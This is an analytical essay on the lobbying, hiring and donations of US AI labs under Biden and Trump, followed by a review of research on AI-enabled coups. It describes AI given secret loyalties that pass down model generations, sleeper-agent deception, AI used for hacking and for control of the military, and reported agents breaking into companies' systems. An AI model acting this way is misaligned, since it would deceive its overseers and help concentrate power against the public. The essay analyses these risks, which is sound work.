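In July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September. No law required these commitments, and no agency could enforce them. They let Biden announce action on AI that Congress had not taken, while the companies appeared beside him as responsible developers on terms they had helped to write. Stargate was a similar trade, in which companies made an unenforceable pledge and received a presidential endorsement.

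Senators courted the same people. A lobbyist who attended told Bloomberg Government that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and the Republican Todd Young held closed discussions on AI policy with Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other technology billionaires.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board of 22 people to advise it on AI in power grids, airports and other critical infrastructure. Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Nadella and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seats, alongside academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, left out Zuckerberg and Musk, saying he had chosen not to include social media companies. So Biden's officials also picked among firms, though a seat on an advisory board is worth much less than an export license.

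The closest precedent for 2025 is in data centers. Altman, Amodei and Huang went to the White House in September 2024 to discuss power and sites for AI, and OpenAI pressed officials to support 5-gigawatt data centers. Biden's order of January 14, 2025, required the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find at least three federal sites each, though developers would pay the full cost of building. Trump's July order on permitting therefore met a request that the labs had already made to Biden, who had largely granted it.

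Some executives changed their public positions when the government changed. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told a Republican-controlled committee that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". OpenAI's commercial interests had also changed, so politics may not be the whole explanation. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to a Republican committee chairman that Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not having objected more openly. By his account, Meta had made some concessions to a Democratic White House, and he disowned them when a Republican presidency looked possible.

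Conservatives also accused Biden's White House of being too close to a lab. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser, hired Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from a Georgetown University research center, to help write AI policy. It also reports that both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The staff later backed policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, when Anthropic was a young company with no product on sale. Shared convictions about AI risk explain the hires at least as well as any plan to help Anthropic. But critics of Trump's ties to AI labs also rely on personal connections followed by a policy the company wanted, and they should discount such evidence equally in both cases.

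### Hiring from both parties

The labs kept up their Democratic ties after Biden left office. A company that expected one faction to hold power indefinitely would have little reason to spend money on ties with the other. Hiring from both parties is a hedge against a change of power.

The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Two of the OpenAI hires came from the office that distributed federal subsidies to chipmakers. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The Revolving Door Project is a progressive watchdog that wants the next Democratic president to keep such people out of senior posts, and it assumes the companies are buying influence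 over that president.

The numbers don't prove much. Thousands of political appointees lose their jobs when the presidency changes party, and in 2025 AI companies were hiring quickly and needed people who understood export controls and defense contracts. The watchdog's count also has no Republican equivalent for comparison, since most of Trump's appointees were still in office.

OpenAI hired some people after they left Trump's administration. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the administration's early AI policy at the White House science office, told Axios that he would lead a new team on frontier policy and the company's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary until August 2026, became a senior adviser on national security, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI наняла экс-министра армии США Дэна Дрисколла*, a report in Russian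 that cites Bloomberg. Driscoll had resigned after disagreements with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, so hiring him was unlikely to please the Pentagon.

OpenAI recruited Democrats in the same year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom and adviser to Hillary Clinton, became its vice president of global policy. Senator Schumer's daughter Jessica took over its state policy work in the Northeast, and a Republican from Meta took the Southeast, according to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* reported that other technology companies were making similar moves because a Democratic House might bring investigations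 and subpoenas.

Anthropic hedged later, and less willingly. It hired several former Biden staff members in early 2025, which annoyed Trump's AI officials. That June it nearly hired a Republican as its chief lobbyist, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in Barack Obama's administration, The Information reported. By 2026 it was paying Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and in May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, according to the Revolving Door Project. It also put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* noted that the appointment followed a public quarrel between Anthropic and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. If this was accommodation, it was not automatic, since Anthropic put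 it off for a year.

A hedge is only moderate evidence against collusion, because a company can make a side bargain with this administration and still protect itself under the next one. A job can also be the reward for collusion, as in Tirole's example of defense contractors. The hiring does show that the companies were preparing for Republicans to lose power.

### What the companies spent

*Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than $1.1 billion in technology-industry "influence spending" during the 2024 campaign and most of 2025, the largest published total. This total is a poor guide to what the companies themselves paid, because $764.5 million of it is political money from individual executives and investors, many of them outside the labs. Musk alone accounts for $351 million.

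The table uses Claypool's figures for lobbying and inaugural gifts.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January–September 2025 | Gift to the 2025 inauguration | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.8 million | $1 million | The company's |
| Amazon | $14.0 million | $1 million | The company's |
| Google | $10.4 million | $1 million | The company's |
| Microsoft | $6.9 million | $1 million | The company's |
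| Nvidia | $3.5 million | $1 million | The company's |
| OpenAI | Below $3.13 million | $1 million | Altman's own |
| Anthropic | Below $3.13 million | $50,000 | The company's |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on his list of the 20 biggest technology lobbyists, and the last company on it spent $3.13 million. So each spent less on federal lobbying than the software company Salesforce.

Meta was on course to spend about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $24 million in 2024, when Biden was president. The 2024 figure was about 1.5 cents for every $100 of Meta's revenue. Electronics and internet companies together spent $314 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, slightly less than the $341 million spent by the drug industry, which has lobbied heavily for decades under presidents of both parties.

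The labs' lobbying spending grew fast, but the growth started before Trump returned to office. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.75 million in 2024, as Lazzaro reported. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, by the Revolving Door Project's count. Anthropic spent more even though it was the lab on the worst terms with the administration. It is hard to explain that spending as a way to buy the administration's favor. It looks more like what a company does when it has problems in Washington.

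Spending on AI lobbying across all industries reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Such counts overstate spending on AI. Bloomberg Government's earlier tally of payments to outside lobbying firms had to include filings that covered both AI and other subjects, because firms don't have to report how much of a fee went to each.

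The inaugural gifts fit the premise less well. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $240 million, more than double the $107 million for his first inauguration and nearly four times the $62 million Biden raised in 2021, when the pandemic had shrunk the event. Microsoft gave $500,000 to each of those earlier committees and $1 million in 2025. Meta had given nothing to either earlier committee. A $1 million gift was therefore unusual by the companies' own past standards, but not among that year's donors, because donations had risen generally. The biggest gift, $5 million, came from the poultry company Pilgrim's Pride. Claypool's technology donors gave $21.6 million, or about 9% of the total.

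The third premise is weakest for executives' personal spending. Musk spent on a scale with few precedents to get Trump elected and then worked for him, which cannot be called accommodation to whoever governs. Claypool lists $50 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as single-issue or bipartisan spending. Later filings showed that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) supporting Trump. OpenAI did not make that gift, but officials who see its president's name on it are unlikely to draw the distinction.

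### What political money buys

If contributions reliably bought policy, even ordinary sums would be alarming. Most research on Congress suggests that they do not.

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little on politics when so much government money was at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examined his question in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defense firms and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. If the donations had bought the contracts, each dollar would have brought in about $10,000 of business, and firms would have rushed to give more. Instead, 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC) to contribute through, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were close to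 the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues then reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. These studies are hard to interpret because groups give to legislators who already agree with them, so money and votes go together even if the money changes nothing. To get around this problem, they used the 0-to-100 scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with their own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

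The 2003 paper "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concluded that most donors give to take part in politics, much as they give to charity, and seldom as an investment. In a sample of 94 top executives, the average political gift over 1997 and 1998 was $7,500, or about 0.05% of a year's pay. The paper also reported an exception, citing another scholar's estimate that $192,000 in contributions saved a sugar program worth more than $5 billion to growers and processors over five years. It allowed that a market for policy might exist in niches like this one.

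A second line of research uses share prices. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch, who summarized their work in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collected data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. They looked at very close races in which a firm had given to only one of the candidates. Luck largely decides such races, so firms whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble firms whose candidate barely lost. If officials repay their donors, the first group's shares should rise relative to the second's, but they did not. The economists also followed betting odds during Senate campaigns to check whether a firm's shares rose as its candidate's chances improved, and again found almost no effect.

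The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value per elected friend. That bound is statistically tight, but 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion is $3 billion, and they concede that giving could still be profitable for a large firm. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, reached a different result using a smaller set of races: close special elections to Congress, which happen at irregular times. He found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% between firms that had backed winners and those that had backed losers. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it does not settle the question.

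Votes in Congress are public, and hundreds of people share each decision. Trump relied more on executive powers, which let a few officials decide a single firm's case. The research closest to that situation is less reassuring.

When Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative let importers apply for exemptions product by product, for instance when no supplier existed outside China. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined who got them. The office approved 1,022 of the 7,015 applications in their sample, as Reason reported. Applications that met the official criteria were more likely to be approved, but so were those from firms that lobbied more or had given to Republicans. Firms that had given to Democrats were less likely to win approval. This is hard to explain if donations only bought a hearing,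 because a gift to the other party should then have had no effect. In ProMarket, the researchers stressed that neither Congress nor any regulator effectively supervised the process.

Donors may differ from other firms in ways the researchers could not measure, and the study covers only one administration, as the researchers acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute. But that administration was Trump's first, so the narrow coverage matters less for judging his second.

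The classic study of personal connections, Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), examined Indonesia under the dictatorship of President Suharto. Fisman compared companies' share prices during six episodes of rumors about Suharto's poor health between 1995 and 1997, using a consulting firm's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much each company depended on him. Shares fell further in the companies that depended on him more. Fisman estimated that connections might account for roughly a quarter of the value of the best-connected firms.

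Results for the United States depend on the circumstances. Fisman and four colleagues later applied the same idea to Vice President Dick Cheney, using events such as his heart trouble. They estimated the value of ties to him at zero and credited American institutions for the result. Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, studied the choice of Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Shares in financial firms with ties to him outperformed the market by about 6% in a day and about 12% in ten days. Investors apparently expected connections to matter when one official had to make large decisions quickly and with few rules.

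Together, these studies suggest that political money and friendship have little influence when many people decide in public under settled rules, and more when a few people have wide discretion over particular firms. American AI policy in 2025 involved both kinds of decision.

### Support the companies did not create

The fourth premise holds well for permitting. Politicians in both parties had complained about slow environmental reviews for years before they talked about AI. In 2023 Biden signed a budget deal with House Republicans that set page limits and deadlines for these reviews, and in 2024 he signed a law exempting many subsidized chip factories from them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled without dissent that judges should defer more to agencies on what the reviews must cover. Trump would probably have eased permitting for data centers even if he had never met with AI executives.

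Preemption of state AI laws had less support. Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into their 2025 tax and spending bill, then had to remove it when senators from their own party objected. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy. The labs had failed to get the ban through Congress but got something smaller from the president alone, which is roughly what the research would predict. But Trump wanted to beat China in AI, and officials who had come to office opposed to regulation disliked having fifty sets of state rules, so it doesn't follow that the labs bought the order.

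The premise is weakest for advanced chips sold to China. Bloomberg Government noted that members of both parties wanted to restrict these sales, and the politicians who opposed them on national security grounds were the same ones who supported easier permits at home. The administration allowed the sales anyway after dealing directly with Nvidia. Several labs had little to gain from the sales, and Anthropic had campaigned for tighter controls.

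### Objections

Establishing all four premises would show only that the conduct was normal, and normal conduct can do harm. The oil import quotas that Stigler described came from ordinary politics and cost consumers billions of dollars a year. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, blamed the government's limited response on the president's ties to the industry, The Jerusalem Post reported. If they were right, ordinary efforts to win political favor had weakened oversight at a dangerous moment.

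A defender can concede this and still point out that the administration opposed AI regulation on principle, so a weak response does not show that the ties caused it. And if the problem is ordinary influence, it calls for the remedies reformers have sought in other industries, such as disclosure, limits on gifts, and waiting periods before officials may join companies they dealt with. This defense works only if the stakes in AI resemble those in oil or drugs. How often companies have behaved this way before is irrelevant if a weakened check could lead to something that no later election can correct.

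The other serious objection is that 2025 was unusual. The reassuring research covers modest, regulated gifts to legislators, but many dealings in 2025 were personal to Trump or specific to one firm. Nvidia's revenue-sharing arrangement and the government's stake in Intel are the best-known examples. Trump's lawsuits against technology companies bear more directly on the labs. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and he sued all three companies as a private citizen. The suits looked weak because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private platforms, and a judge had dismissed the one against Twitter in 2022. All three companies settled after Trump won the 2024 election. Meta agreed to pay $25 million, mostly toward his presidential library, and Musk's X, formerly Twitter, agreed to pay about $10 million. Google's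 settlement included $22 million for the ballroom Trump was building at the White House.

Three of the five American frontier labs thus belong to, or have merged with, a company that paid to settle a private claim by the president who regulates them. Google's payment toward the ballroom was more than twice what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Companies often settle weak cases to be rid of them, and a defender could call these payments accommodation under pressure. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention models in which politicians collect large sums by threatening firms and change policy very little in return. But that would be a kind of extortion with no parallel in the Biden years, and it would be hard to call it routine.

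The best reply is that Anthropic got similar treatment to its rivals in 2025. If Trump's officials had handed out federal AI business the way the trade office handed out tariff exemptions, Anthropic should have done badly, because it gave the inauguration a twentieth of what its rivals gave, hired Biden's staff and opposed the ban on state AI laws. Yet its Pentagon agreement had the same ceiling as those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it did no worse than they did with civilian agencies or the Genesis Mission. This is only one company over one year, and the Pentagon turned on Anthropic in 2026. Still, in 2025, when the money and flattery were most visible, the labs that offered more of both did not visibly get better terms.

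The industry's generosity also did not protect it for long. By June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown on their companies worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting summarized in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). If the companies had struck a lasting bargain with the administration, they should have fared better. But the complaint also shows how much Trump's officials could do to these companies without a new law, and firms facing such discretion have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the officials who hold it.

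## The safety argument that these ties carry a distinctive risk

The safety argument is that once a government and a few AI companies need each other, the ties of 2025 could make it easier for officials and executives to abuse power together and harder for anyone to stop them. It does not include a claim that executives and officials conspired in 2025, and it could be right even if all of them acted in good faith.

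Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from systemic risks, which emerge from many decisions without anyone intending them. They class the concentration of power as systemic. The safety argument combines the two, since it holds that companies and officials gradually come to depend on each other for ordinary reasons and that someone later deliberately exploits that dependence.

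### The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

The safety argument starts with *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that the research organization Forethought published in April 2025, a month before the Gulf deals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how a small group, or even one person, could seize power by using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation a coup would otherwise require. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

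They had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and they acknowledged that the systems of 2025 fell far short. They made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios they found most plausible, the person who seizes power starts out with a much more modest aim.

They identify three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems.

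A president who filled the armed forces and the agencies with AI that obeyed only him would no longer have to persuade soldiers or civil servants to carry out an illegal order. He might also be able to install such AI openly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson imagined a president insisting that military AI must obey the commander in chief, just as drones always have. Davidson thinks a robot army that answers to one person clearly goes against the Constitution's design, but he is not confident that the text forbids one, since its drafters never considered the possibility.

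Secret loyalties are more useful to a company executive than to someone with public authority to command others. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. A chief executive could order the company's internal AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until a later model was running military equipment. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues say such deception is still basic and easy to discover, but they expect it to become much harder to detect.

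Exclusive access lets a few people use far stronger systems than anyone else can. To show how large that advantage could be, Davidson and colleagues estimated how many human-level AI workers one company might run in 2030. Epoch AI had projected that the largest company would have the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies typically use about 40% of that capacity, for a total of roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers around the clock. This assumes that AI will get as much thinking out of each operation as a brain does, and nobody knows when that will be true.

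Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- a leader gets the systems designed to obey him alone;
- a developer gives them a secret loyalty;
- someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes control of some systems and disables others;
- someone uses AI to design and build a private force quickly and in secret.

A president could also use AI for older methods, such as watching opponents, selectively enforcing neglected laws against them, and replacing officials who might refuse to go along. Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI systems themselves.

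### What the report leaves to others

Very little of this concerns companies and governments depending on each other. Davidson and colleagues mostly treat executives and officials as separate threats, and sometimes as each other's enemies. In one of their scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has grown too powerful, and the chief executive has his robot workforce build an army of small drones.

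They want contracts to give companies and governments substantial bargaining power over each other, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects, which comes close to the opposite of the safety argument. Their main warning about dependence is that if a government had a single AI supplier, every system it used would have the same hidden loyalties and security flaws. They also compare AI to oil. Governments that live off oil revenue often become less accountable to citizens because they rely less on taxing them, and revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

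Tirole's account of unwritten bargains adds to the argument about dependence, as do public warnings about the companies' power from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he felt "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies, "almost by accident". In a January 2026 essay, he warned that personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars would bring outsize political influence. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

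In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide they must. He expects this to get harder as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, as investors pay for data centers on the assumption that progress will continue, and as richer companies lobby against limits. He is not writing about coups, but a government that depends too much on an industry to restrain it also can't easily punish a company within it.

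Davidson's interview suggests that a president and an AI company could abuse power more easily together than alone, because each would supply what the other lacks. The company has exclusive access to its newest models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But a president can install loyal systems openly and claim the right to do so. A company would have to hide the loyalty from every tester, including testers with better methods five years later.

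Combined, these ideas make an argument with five premises:

1. The companies and the state each control something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. Such dependence makes side bargains easier to strike and costlier to leave.
3. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers, officials and workers to go along.
4. Sufficiently capable AI could replace much of that cooperation.
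5. The existing checks are slow, or they rely on the same people.

If all five premises hold, ties that deepen the dependence raise the chance of a joint abuse of power, although that chance may still be small. The first premise is a factual claim about chips, sites, contracts and software. If only the first two hold, the ties are an ordinary problem of capture and collusion, of the kind economists have studied since Stigler, because it is the other three that would make AI different from other industries.

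### Side bargains

Dependence on the government raises the cost of refusing its requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials ask a lab to drop a contract term that forbids using its model to search citizens' records in bulk. Agreeing would cost the lab $300 million in lost customers and departing staff. If refusing would cost it only a $200 million contract, the lab should refuse. But if the same officials also control a data-center lease worth $1 billion to the lab, refusing could cost it $1.2 billion, which gives it a strong reason to agree.

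The officials may be in a similar position. An agency that could replace the lab's software within a week would lose little by acting on a report that the software was unsafe, but officials might put the report aside if replacing it would take two years. When both sides would lose a lot if the relationship ended, each has a reason to keep quiet about what the other does wrong.

Officials and labs want different things, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. A president wants control and credit, while a company wants profit and freedom from interference. Executives who helped a president seize power would also be in danger afterward. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with enough loyal AI could do without even the people who had supported the coup, which gives a far-sighted executive good reason to refuse.

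Defenders of the premise can answer that the two sides need to agree only on the next step, such as a surveillance tool for the government and a license for the company, rather than on a coup. By the time their aims clash, each may have too much to lose by leaving or telling the public. This fits the coup report's view that the person behind a coup often starts with modest ambitions.

Dependence can also hinder collusion. A government that cannot replace a lab has to take its objections seriously, and Davidson and colleagues want companies to have this bargaining power. Much depends on secrecy, because customers, employees and Congress can back a lab that refuses publicly, while a lab that bargains in private can trade its veto for something else. The premise that dependence helps collusion is therefore more convincing for private favors than for published contracts, and it is the premise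 that the coup report supports least.

### Why coups have needed many people

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies. Davidson's explanation draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new leader. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the silence that follows to make the claim seem true. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

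In the United States, soldiers strongly expect each other to obey the Constitution, so such a bluff would be hard to pull off. Civilian cooperation also matters. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society refused to work with it.

Even the coups that succeeded with only a few battalions depended on mass cooperation, because the rest of the army had to stand aside. Plotters cannot count on that where most soldiers expect their colleagues to resist.

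Elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within are a more serious problem for the premise. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the limits on their power, without advanced AI and with the help of many willing officials. A large staff therefore does not guarantee restraint. Davidson replies that human followers still slow a leader down, because the leader has to offer them an ideology or a plausible excuse for each step, and some of them will balk at the worst measures. On this reading, the premise is about how fast and how openly a leader can act, and a slow takeover at least gives opponents time to win an election or a court case.

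### Whether AI could replace them

A coup would not require AI to replace everyone. Davidson suggests that one could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10% would make it look as if the plotters had won, and no one would challenge them. Strikes would also lose their force if AI systems and robots could do the strikers' work. In his essay, Amodei warns of "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", as quoted by UIC Law Library.

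No country has an army like that, and Davidson and colleagues do not claim that one does. Davidson described several obstacles that would remain even with much better AI. A real military would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, and a lab's general model would have to secretly make all of them controllable. Contractors would review the designs. The armed forces already look for foreign sabotage and might find a domestic plot in the same way. He also expected AI to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because answers in politics can't be checked quickly and automatically.

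Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a further obstacle. An executive who trained an AI system to deceive everyone else would have to wonder whether it was deceiving him too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that might put off someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company could have better tests than outsiders and could keep those tests out of training, so that the model never learned to pass them. He agreed that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to spread it through the armed forces.

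Proponents answer the objection that the technology does not exist yet by saying that the capabilities could arrive quickly, while safeguards take years to write, test and agree on. They add that if agencies get used to weak AI systems that follow any instruction from the top, they may be slow to accept stronger systems that refuse some.

The premise covers two kinds of work, and the evidence for them differs. Replacing soldiers would require far more robots and weapons than any army has, but replacing the staff who read files, monitor communications and pick targets for investigation would mostly require software. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Selective enforcement is therefore the nearer danger, since an administration could use AI to apply those powers against its opponents long before it could do without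 soldiers.

### The comparison with defense contractors

The same reasoning seems to imply that every large arms maker poses this risk. The Pentagon relies on Lockheed Martin for fighter aircraft and provides most of the company's business. Arms makers hire former officers and lobby for the weapons they make. The public often overpays as a result, but no American arms maker has tried to take over the country.

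Filan put this objection to Davidson, who could not think of any arms maker that had staged a coup with its own weapons. The nearest precedent he offered was the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. He gave two reasons why arms makers have been safe. Their weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law. There are also several arms makers, so they would have to conspire with each other.

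Davidson thinks AI could change both. Autonomous weapons would need no soldiers, so their makers would supply the whole force. The number of companies with the most capable AI could also shrink to three or fewer. If one lab's AI had designed every weapon, the number of factories that built them would make little difference.

Unlike a fighter aircraft, a general AI model might be able to do the work of the auditor who reviews its price and the lawyer who says that a mission is illegal. A lab could therefore end up supplying the government with both the means to carry out an order and replacements for the staff who are supposed to question it.

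For now, the comparison still favors the skeptics on the number of suppliers. There are five American frontier labs, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues argued that the field was already narrow, since only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They expected it to narrow further for three reasons:

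- the cost of training the largest models was heading past $1 billion;
- a lab whose AI could do AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals;
- a government might merge the leading projects for the sake of national security.

Proponents of this argument accept that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several, but they still see a serious risk with several. Rivalry makes it harder for one company to seize power alone, because other companies can examine its systems and sell alternatives. It restrains a president less, because he can ask a second lab if the first refuses. A president could also install loyal systems from one lab while other labs kept selling equally good ones to the public. The defense-contractor comparison is therefore more reassuring about a coup by a company than about one led by officials with a company's help.

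### Slow checks

Amodei has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, because of how slowly they move. He wrote that in four years, AI models went from barely being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A lawsuit can also take four years, so if a company wins in court after its models have spread through an agency, the ruling may change little.

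The other half of the premise, besides speed, is that courts, inspectors and election officials depend on people to report violations and carry out rulings. If an agency replaces those people with AI systems that answer to its head, there may be nobody left to leak a document or refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this in bodies that exist to limit the executive, such as electoral commissions.

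Filan asked why, in any such scenario, other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Judges, legislators and reporters could use it to read documents faster and spot abuses earlier. Davidson replied that the plotters would have either better AI than everyone else or control over things that intelligence alone cannot provide. An opponent's AI can analyze an order and recommend resistance, but it cannot run on the government's robots or sign a document that requires an official's signature. He conceded that officials who still did their own work could use any AI they liked, including one that helped them resist.

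That concession means the checks would fail after institutions had replaced their people, but in 2025 agencies were buying chatbots for staff who still made the decisions. Similarly, Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but he thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse and that company influence worsens this dependence. In his view, a later Congress or president could undo the lobbying relationships of 2025 more easily than the reliance on AI that might follow from them.

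### After Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model defensively, for example to repair flaws before attackers found them.

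Mythos made the hacking route in the coup report less speculative. If one model can do the work of a team of specialists, someone needs fewer people's cooperation to disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment. But there were still no robot armies to hack, and someone who disrupted a government would still be far from able to replace it.

The restricted release of Mythos also gave proponents and skeptics a real case of exclusive access to debate. Davidson and colleagues had recommended that developers give strong hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and Glasswing did roughly that. They had also wanted several independent parties to oversee the use of such tools, but one company decided which organizations were important and trustworthy enough to have Mythos. A group planning a coup would have good reason to pressure or infiltrate such a company. Skeptics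 can answer that exclusive access rarely lasts, because other labs soon build something similar. That would weaken any one company's position, but it would also give more people access to the same kind of tools.

Barnett, who wrote after Mythos appeared, wants governments to be able to stop the training of dangerous models. He recommends that they keep chips in a small number of large data centers they can monitor, limit direct sales to small buyers, and keep chip production concentrated. This conflicts with the coup report, in which Davidson and colleagues prefer to spread power over AI among many parties, though they admit that a central project could improve security and slow a reckless race. A government could use the powers Barnett recommends to stop a dangerous lab, but also to favor an obedient one. Which risk looks worse depends largely on whether one worries more about uncontrolled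 AI or about what people would do with AI they control.

### The proposed remedies

Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several independent labs. The AI that designs the weapons must also come from several labs, since a single lab's model could otherwise plant the same hidden loyalty in every manufacturer's products. Systems from different labs could also monitor each other. This would protect a government against a disloyal supplier, but it would do less for the labs. Each lab would still need the government's licenses and sites, while the government would depend less on any one lab, which would shift the balance of power toward officials.

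They also want published rules on how governments may use AI. Government systems should not serve a party's interests, and no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several officials before acting. Developers would write these limits into their contracts and model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Where secrecy is necessary, they would publish a redacted version and show the full text to auditors and to legislators from all major parties.

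Contract terms have the advantage that a government cannot change them alone, but the limits they set are only as strong as the company's ability to withstand government pressure. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change such terms in their 2026 dispute.

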